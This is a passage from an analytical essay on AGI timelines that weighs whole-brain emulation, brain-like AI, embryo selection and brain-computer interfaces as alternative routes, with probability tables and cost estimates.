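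Better scans alone won't show how a brain's connections change as it learns. Researchers have to destroy the tissue to map all of its connections, so they can't map the same brain before and after it learns something. They can study a few connections in a dish, but neurons there may not change as they do in a living animal. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs also affect learning, through chemical processes that simple models of changing connections don't include.

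Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a test for emulations of animal brains. Researchers would train an animal, scan its brain and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. They could then try to teach the emulation something new. An emulation with fixed connections could pass the first part of the test but not the second.

Learning could also require a more detailed emulation. If learning depends on proteins and gene activity, the model would have to work at level 7 instead of level 5, unless researchers found simpler rules with the same effect. By the roadmap's figures, level 7 would take 10,000 times as much computing power and delay the hardware by 15 to 25 years.

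A human emulation that can't learn would still be very valuable to neuroscientists. But it would be like a person who can't remember this morning, and it could do few of the jobs that people do. If the first convincing emulation in Schons's forecast has fixed connections and so can't learn, an emulation that could transform the economy would probably come later.

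## How much would brain emulation change the date?

If there are two ways to reach transformative machine intelligence, it arrives when the first one succeeds. Adding brain emulation to a forecast that puts AGI in the 2050s can make the median up to eight years earlier, but it has almost no effect on a forecast that puts AGI before 2030.

### Combining the two routes

Call the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year through ordinary AI development F_AI, and the chance that whole-brain emulation has arrived F_WBE. If the two routes are independent, so that fast or slow progress on one is no guide to progress on the other, the chance that at least one has arrived is

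1 − (1 − F_AI)(1 − F_WBE)

Each bracket is the chance that one route has not succeeded yet, and their product is the chance that neither has. If AI has a 40% chance of succeeding by some year and emulation has a 20% chance, the product is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the chance of at least one succeeding is 52%. Adding 40% and 20% would give 60%, which is too high because it double-counts the futures in which both arrive.

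For a slow-AI forecast, we use the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026. After allowing for the experts' doubt that AGI will come this century, their answers give a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For emulation, we use the main version of Sandberg's model, which has a median of 2064. To fill in the table between the published figures, we assume that each chance rises evenly.

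| By the end of | AI | Emulation | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% | 22% |
| 2049 | 38% | 18% | 49% |
| 2057 | 49% | 34% | 67% |
| 2065 | 60% | 52% | 81% |

The chance that transformative machine intelligence has arrived reaches 50% around 2057 if we count only AI, and around 2049 if we also count brain emulation. Emulation is still unlikely by 2049, but the chance from AI alone is already close enough to 50% that a small extra chance from emulation makes up the difference.

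Suppose that AI progress is fast and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. In Sandberg's model, emulation has only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, and a far smaller chance before 2030. Even a 0.1% chance before 2030 would raise the probability that either arrives by then only from 50% to 50.05%. If the chance of AGI were rising by ten percentage points a year, this would make the median date about two days earlier.

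Emulation could still lower the chance of a late arrival in a forecast that expects AI soon. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI would not match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until after 2050. In Sandberg's model, emulation has about a 20% chance of arriving by then. If the two are independent, the chance that neither arrives by 2050 is about 8%.

The eight-year shift in the slow-AI case also depends on the price of computing. Sandberg's exponential price curve puts the median date for emulation at 2115 and leaves almost no chance of it arriving before 2057, so the combined median returns to 2057. That curve is probably too pessimistic, but it shows that changing the hardware price forecast alone can remove the whole shift.

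### Why eight years is an upper bound

The 2049 date is based on the assumptions that emulation is certain to work eventually, that the first emulation is immediately useful, and that the two routes are independent. Relaxing any of them makes the shift smaller.

| Assumption about emulation | Combined median in the slow-AI case |
|---|---|
| Certain to arrive, useful at once and independent of AI | 2049 |
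| A 20% chance that computers never become powerful enough | 2050 |
| The same, and only a 50% chance that anyone can emulate a brain at all | 2053 |
| Certain to arrive, but useful only ten years after the first success | 2054 |
| Certain to arrive, but perfectly linked to AI | 2057 |

The 20% in the second row comes from Sandberg's model, but the 50% in the third and the ten-year delay in the fourth are only illustrations. A delay could happen if the first emulations can't learn or cost too much to run.

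The last row shows the strongest possible link between the routes, in which the futures with the earliest AI are also those with the earliest emulation. The chance that at least one has arrived by a given year is then the larger of the two chances. Since AI has the larger chance in every year up to 2057, emulation does not change the median.

The true link between the routes is weaker than that, but probably substantial. Both need cheap chips and patient investors, and emulation researchers already rely on AI to trace neurons. If chips stop getting cheaper or AI tools stop improving, both routes will be late. So if AI is slow, emulation is less likely to arrive first than the formula implies. Given this link and some doubt about whether emulation is feasible, a shift of a few years is more realistic than eight.

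Forecasters have also given emulation a much smaller chance of coming first than the slow-AI case implies. If we use the panel's dates for AGI and Sandberg's distribution for emulation, and assume the two routes are independent, emulation has more than a 40% chance of arriving first. The economist Robin Hanson has bet that it will. Barnett asked Metaculus users about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and by 2024 the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. The two estimates differ partly because Metaculus users expect AGI earlier than the panel does.

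### Could brain research speed up ordinary AI?

The formula leaves out any effect that brain research has on AI before an emulation runs. An AI designer could make do with much less knowledge of the brain than an emulation requires. A general learning method copied from one part of the brain might be enough, with ordinary machine learning filling in the rest. If so, research aimed at emulation would produce useful ideas for AI well before it produced an emulation, and it would first affect the forecast by raising F_AI.

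How much emulation research changed the date would depend on what it discovered. AI designers would most like to know how brains learn, but a wiring diagram mainly shows the structure an animal's brain has ended up with. Emulation researchers would also need to know how brains learn to make emulation economically useful, so AI companies would most want to copy that same discovery.

Investors are already funding this kind of transfer. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Thomas Reardon was raising about $500 million for a company called Flourish, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish uses neuroscience and maps of the brain's wiring to design AI that needs far less energy. Jeff Bezos reportedly backed the round (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). If Flourish succeeds, it will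 produce better or cheaper AI rather than an emulated person.

The past record suggests that the effect will be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress on average, and that the most likely figure is zero. It also estimates that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by less than a day. The same calculation gives about four days for Flourish's $500 million. These figures are rough, and most of the detailed calculations came from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model that helped write the memo.

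An average effect of a few days could hide a small chance of a much larger one. Deep learning might lack something important that is easiest to find by studying the brain. The memo tries out a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, which would save one year per decade on average, and calls this generous. Such a discovery would be most valuable if AI were otherwise going to be slow, so brain research could matter in that case even if nobody ever completes an emulation.

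### Emulation after AGI

If AGI comes first, it could help finish emulation decades before Sandberg's median date, but researchers would still have to wait for slow laboratory work. The memo estimates that emulation would come at least about a year after AGI, and describes three steps that have to happen largely in order.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature, and researchers would probably need several batches |
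| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers have to scan a whole brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Together the steps take between 7 and 20 months. Researchers would reach the low end only if they had about $10 billion of equipment and nearly everything worked the first time. Finishing the human scan in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, and finishing it in three months would take four times as many. More microscopes would not shorten the chemical preparation.

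Mistakes could add a lot of time. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later found they had failed to record an important molecule, they would have to start again with another brain. They might also want to test the method on monkeys first.

A superintelligence might find a faster method, such as replacing many of the experiments on growing neurons with detailed molecular simulations. According to the memo, scanning a living brain is less promising, because nobody knows how to get petabytes of data out of one without damaging it. That is a good reason not to expect a shortcut, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could invent.

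Under these estimates, AGI in 2029 could lead to human emulation in the early 2030s. That would not change the date of transformative machine intelligence, because AGI would already exist. It does make the routes more correlated, because AGI has already arrived in many of the futures with early emulation. Emulation adds nothing to the combined chance in those cases.

### Would the first emulation transform anything?

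An emulation that costs far more than a human worker would be a major scientific achievement but would have little direct effect on the economy. The memo estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run.

The emulation needs most of those chips for their memory. At the high end of the estimate, the state of all the brain's connections takes up about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the data takes roughly 44,000 chips, even though far fewer could do the arithmetic. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an hour's worth of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the memo's assumed rate of $200 for a senior professional.

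At these prices, emulations would be too expensive to meet the expert panel's definition of AGI, even if they could do every job. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

But these are 2026 prices, and few people expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept growing 1.5-fold a year, costs would fall 200-fold in 13 years, and an emulation that would cost $40,000 an hour to run today would cost about $2 an hour by 2050. Emulations could stay expensive for much longer if memory gets cheaper more slowly than computation, or if the trend doesn't last another quarter of a century. Still, high running costs are mainly an objection to emulations that arrive soon.

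Sandberg included cost in his forecast. He assumed that emulations start to compete with human workers when the computer for one costs about $1 million, and calculated how many emulations $1 million of computing would run at the time of the first success. That number depends on which problem researchers solve last.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation would need a computer that costs between $1 million and $1 billion. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the cost of an emulation would take 17 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million. The date of the first emulation would therefore not be the date of the transformation.

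If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, $1 million would buy up to about a thousand emulations in many runs, and billions in the most extreme quarter of runs. The largest numbers come from runs in which the brain is simple to emulate but the breakthrough arrives late, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these numbers. If emulation ever works, an abrupt change is more likely than it seemed in 2014, because neuroscience now looks like the main bottleneck.

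Electricity could still slow the change. In most of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation uses far more energy than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production in 2010.

### Hanson's case for a sudden change

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that cheap emulations, which he calls ems, would replace people in most jobs and could make the world economy double every few weeks. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. Raising and educating a human worker takes about two decades, but the number of ems could grow as fast as factories could build computers. Ems could also help build those factories, so growth in labour and hardware would reinforce each other.

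Copying would also keep wages low. As Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* explains, most ems would earn just enough to pay for their energy and computer time. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, but in Hanson's baseline an em economy would double at least once a month. Two years of monthly doublings would make it about 17 million times as large.

Hanson bases his estimate of the growth rate partly on history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum), he writes that the economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era, a 60-fold increase in speed. *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) adds that in both earlier changes, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, the new growth rate took over within one doubling time of the old economy. If that pattern holds, the next change would take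 less than 15 years, and Hanson expects it to take less than a decade.

The exact growth rate is very uncertain. A 60-fold increase would cut the doubling time from 15 years to three months, and a 180-fold increase would cut it to one month. We can't infer from only two earlier transitions which is more likely, or whether there will be a third. The pattern also doesn't show what would cause the next transition. Ordinary AI can be copied as easily as an em, so Hanson's argument about copying is a reason to expect fast growth from whichever route succeeds first.

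In a critical review of Hanson's book, Econlib (2016) grants that emulation may be possible but complains that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". One objection is that Hanson claims to set aside the philosophy of mind but doesn't really do so. That objection has little bearing on growth, because an emulation could do the same work whether or not it was conscious.

The more serious problem for Hanson's forecast is its assumption that emulation will come first. In *Researcher returns diminish*, he estimated that at past rates, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical part of the field. He also assumed that AI progresses in step with the economy, which would double about 20 times in three centuries. If an em economy doubled every month, the same 20 doublings would take 20 months. On these assumptions, emulation would bring human-level AI forward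 by centuries.

Recent AI progress has made that starting estimate very hard to defend. Even the relatively cautious expert panel expects AGI within decades, not centuries. If AGI arrives before emulation, companies will have little reason to wait for ems. The memo argues that AI built for a job would do it better and more cheaply than an emulated human, because the brain evolved under physical limits that engineers don't face. This seems right for most work, though some customers might still want a particular person.

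### What would make emulation matter again?

Emulation would matter most if AI development halted for a long time. If governments stopped work on AI shortly before AGI and kept the ban in place until 2060, Sandberg's distribution gives about a 41% chance that emulation would arrive before the ban ended, or 33% after allowing for the runs in which hardware never becomes good enough. A ban that ended in 2035 would make almost no difference.

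A ban would also weaken the usual link between the two routes, because it would delay AI without necessarily delaying emulation. Some AI researchers and investors might even move into brain research. But the ban could restrict the chips and AI tools that emulation researchers need, and governments might extend it to brain research if they thought the results would help someone build AGI.

If the halt came just after AGI instead, it could be much shorter, since AGI could help researchers finish an emulation in a year or two. Even a halt that short might be hard to maintain. A ban with a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a year.

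Emulation could also arrive sooner if it were funded on the scale of AI. The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. An extra $1 billion would pay for a decade or more of work at the present rate, but such a small field could not use it quickly, because training more people and building laboratories would take years. According to the memo, new money would probably bring almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

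If much larger funding brought every date in Sandberg's distribution forward by ten years, the combined median would move from 2049 to about 2045 in the slow-AI case and would be only about six weeks earlier in the fast-AI case.

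## What if the current approach stalls, or another route overtakes it?

Even without a ban, AI development could stall if the current approach can't reach AGI. Today's leading systems are mostly large language models, which developers train to predict human text and then improve with reinforcement learning. If that isn't enough, the arrival date of AGI depends on how soon researchers find what is missing, or how soon they succeed by a route that doesn't need it.

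### How many researchers doubt the current approach?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. It found that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. They could skip topics, so the 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people. For example, about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

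Someone who thinks AI needs one more idea, which will take five years to find, would give the same answer as someone who expects to wait a century, so the answer doesn't imply that AGI is far away. The 76% also can't be read as a probability, because "unlikely" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put high-level machine intelligence in 2047, and many people could accept that date while doubting that the current approach will get there.

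The survey is also old by the standards of this field. When AAAI published it in March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about an hour, compared with 27 hours in November 2026. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would have to rely at least half on symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. Models that are still mainly neural networks have since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so that estimate now looks too high, at least for mathematics.

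### Three critics of language models

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 and did much of the early work on neural networks for vision, left Meta to build "world models" at his company AMI Labs. A world model learns to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of its own actions. In early 2025, LeCun told the news agency AFP that scaling up language models would not reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025), and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considers them a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

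LeCun gave no date for AGI in Seoul. According to a Chinese report of the speech, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. Those skills make up much of AI research. If LeCun is right, capable robots and the full automation of labour would come later than language-model trends suggest, but the Automated Coder might not be delayed. Automated researchers could then work on world models too.

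Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI has to learn from its own experience. At a conference in China in July 2026, he argued that training on human data had reached its limit, because developers had used up much of the best data and the method can't generate new knowledge. He also said that language models have no goals or rewards, so they can't judge whether they have acted well (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*).

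Sutton's proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its situation, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill for doing so. It also learns what each skill leads to, so it can plan in large steps. For example, Sutton says it should be able to answer whether accepting a job would make you happy, which people don't work out by predicting individual movements. He admitted that researchers can't build the full design yet and said AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). That month he also co-founded a company, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

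Twenty years from that speech is 2046, four years before the expert panel's conditional median for AGI. So one of the best-known critics of language models expects AGI at least as soon as many people who have no particular objection to them.

François Chollet designed the ARC tests, sets of puzzles that most people find easy but that AI can't solve by recalling similar examples. His best-known remark is that OpenAI "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much attention to language models. He said this in 2024, though *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted it in October. In 2025 he said that newer models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems, so he had cut his estimate of the wait for AGI from about ten years to about five, which implies a date of around 2030.

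Recent results count against the strongest forms of these criticisms. AI has solved many open problems and, in November 2026, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to maintain that current methods can't generate new knowledge. Sutton could reply that much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, which he has always recommended. He cited AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, as evidence that learning from experience works. If so, the current approach already includes part of his alternative, and developers may be able to add other missing ideas without starting again.

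The criticisms about physical skill and continual learning have held up better, and leading models still don't meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a position between the critics and the AI companies. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. Experiments would then become much easier, and good ideas would become more valuable than skilled programming, but Lambert doesn't think this would make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, a trend in coding ability could continue for years without showing when AGI will arrive.

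### Brain-like AI

Brain-like AI would use the brain's learning methods without scanning and copying any particular brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet it has allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.

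The slowest step would be discovering how the cortex learns. Byrnes expects everything after that to happen very quickly.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Wait until AGI, from 2025 | Probably 5–25 years |
| Hardware needed for training | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Time to train to adult human level | A couple of weeks |
| Work from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
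| Calendar time for that work | 0–2 years |

Byrnes says the *AI 2027* scenario has the same step taking millions of person-years. He expects far less work because a brain-like system, unlike a language model, could not become useful by imitating people. It would have to build up its understanding from nothing, much as the program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its designers would have solved most of the hard problems. They could then go past human level by making it larger, running it faster and copying it.

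If Byrnes is right, AGI could arrive late and superintelligence would follow almost immediately. Forecasters would not see this coming from trends in time horizons or revenue, because the new systems would look much less useful than language models until shortly before overtaking them. Slower growth in computing power would hardly delay the new systems.

Ajeya Cotra ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP because some company would probably have paid for so little computation already. The same reasoning is a strong objection to Byrnes's estimate. Byrnes answers that nobody has found the right algorithm, however cheap it would be to run. That is possible, but neuroscientists have been looking for decades, so there is little reason to expect success in any particular year. The best argument for an earlier date is that more people can now afford to try. A training run with roughly as much computation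 as a brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the price is falling.

Byrnes makes clear that the 0–30 person-years are a guess. If the brain relies on many separate tricks, researchers might find them one at a time and progress would be gradual. Byrnes also predicts that language models will never be more than useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI. That is harder to believe given METR's finding that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. If language models can find the missing idea, their progress also affects when brain-like AI arrives.

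### Embryo selection

People could also raise human intelligence first, so that smarter researchers build the machines. In embryo selection, a fertility clinic creates several embryos from the same parents, reads their DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains, assuming that predicted IQ varies among the embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. On average, the best of ten embryos is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

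| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | Up to 65 |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain in IQ, whereas repeating the selection in each generation keeps adding to it. Even a moderate gain would greatly increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people. About 0.13% of people score above 145 on a standard IQ scale, and that share would rise to about 1.3% if everyone's score rose by 11.5 points.

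The estimates assume much better genetic prediction than clinics have had. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) found that using the predictors of the time to choose the best of about ten embryos would gain only around 2.5 IQ points.

Even with better predictors, the main delay would be the roughly two decades that children take to grow up. A child selected in 2027 would start a research career around 2050, and five generations would take about a century. Shulman and Bostrom discussed iterated embryo selection as a way to shorten this. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again. This could fit several generations into a few years, though the last generation would still have to grow up.

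Embryo selection therefore can't affect a forecast that puts AGI in the 2030s. It could matter under the expert panel's slower forecast, whose median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a generation of unusually able scientists might shorten the remaining wait, but only if many parents had started using embryo selection decades earlier.

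### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, risks that a paralysed patient might accept but a healthy person probably wouldn't. Most of the benefits are also available without surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the hard part is making sense of the information. A faster connection wouldn't help unless the brain could also think faster.

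Sending thoughts directly from one person to another would be harder still. Each brain represents ideas in its own way, so a device would have to translate between them, which people already do with language.

Later evidence supports Bostrom's doubts. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour, such as typing or speaking, carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. The limit seems to be inside the brain, so a faster connection to a computer wouldn't remove it.

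The most impressive brain implants have restored lost abilities. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly but produced 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Faster implants may eventually match normal speech, but nobody has shown how an implant would make someone a better scientist, and each new design needs years of surgical trials. This route therefore gives little reason to change any forecast date.

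### Why many routes help, and when they don't

Bostrom discussed five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He argued that having so many routes should make us more confident of reaching superintelligence eventually, because if one is blocked, people can continue along another. Progress on one route can also speed up another. For example, people with enhanced intelligence would do better AI research, even if they never became superintelligent.

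More routes also make an early arrival more likely, since only one has to succeed. An extra route can delay the first success only if it takes people or money away from a faster one, as Chollet accused OpenAI of doing.

The argument is weaker if the same problem would delay several routes. A long economic depression would reduce funding for all of them, and if intelligence depends on poorly understood details of the brain, both brain-like AI and emulation will be late. A route that takes 40 years also can't support a forecast whose median is ten years away.

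### A mixed forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the current approach will succeed. If it does, she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2036. In the other 30% of cases, AGI needs a discovery that nobody can foresee. She gives this discovery the same chance each year and an even chance of arriving within 30 years. These numbers are invented, but they make the effect of her doubt easy to calculate. For the first ten years, the chance that AGI has arrived after t years is

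0.7 × t/10 + 0.3 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

The total reaches 50% after six and a half years, in mid-2033. By the end of 2036 the current approach has either succeeded or failed, and the first term stays at 0.7. The total reaches 90% only when the discovery is two-thirds likely to have arrived, after 47.5 years. The table shows how the dates change with her doubt about the current approach.

| Chance that AGI needs the discovery | Median | 90th percentile |
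|---|---|---|
| 0% | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
| 10% | Mid-2032 | Late 2036 |
| 30% | Mid-2033 | Mid-2074 |
| 50% | Spring 2035 | 2096 |
| 75% | Mid-2044 | 2114 |

If a forecaster thinks the current approach has a 30% chance of failing, her median moves by only a year and a half, but her 90th percentile moves by almost 39 years. Two forecasters with nearly the same median could therefore disagree a lot about whether the current approach will work. For her median to move by a decade, a forecaster would have to think the approach will probably fail.

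The difficulty of the discovery also mainly affects the late dates. If AI speeds up research enough to give the discovery an even chance within 15 years instead of 30, the 90th percentile in the 30% case moves from mid-2074 to late 2050, while the median moves by less than six months.

A slow extra route has a similar effect. Suppose she adds one that can't succeed before 2052, but whose chance of having succeeded then rises steadily to 50% by the end of 2071. If it is independent of the others, the 90th percentile in the 30% case moves from mid-2074 to about the end of 2061, and the median doesn't change.
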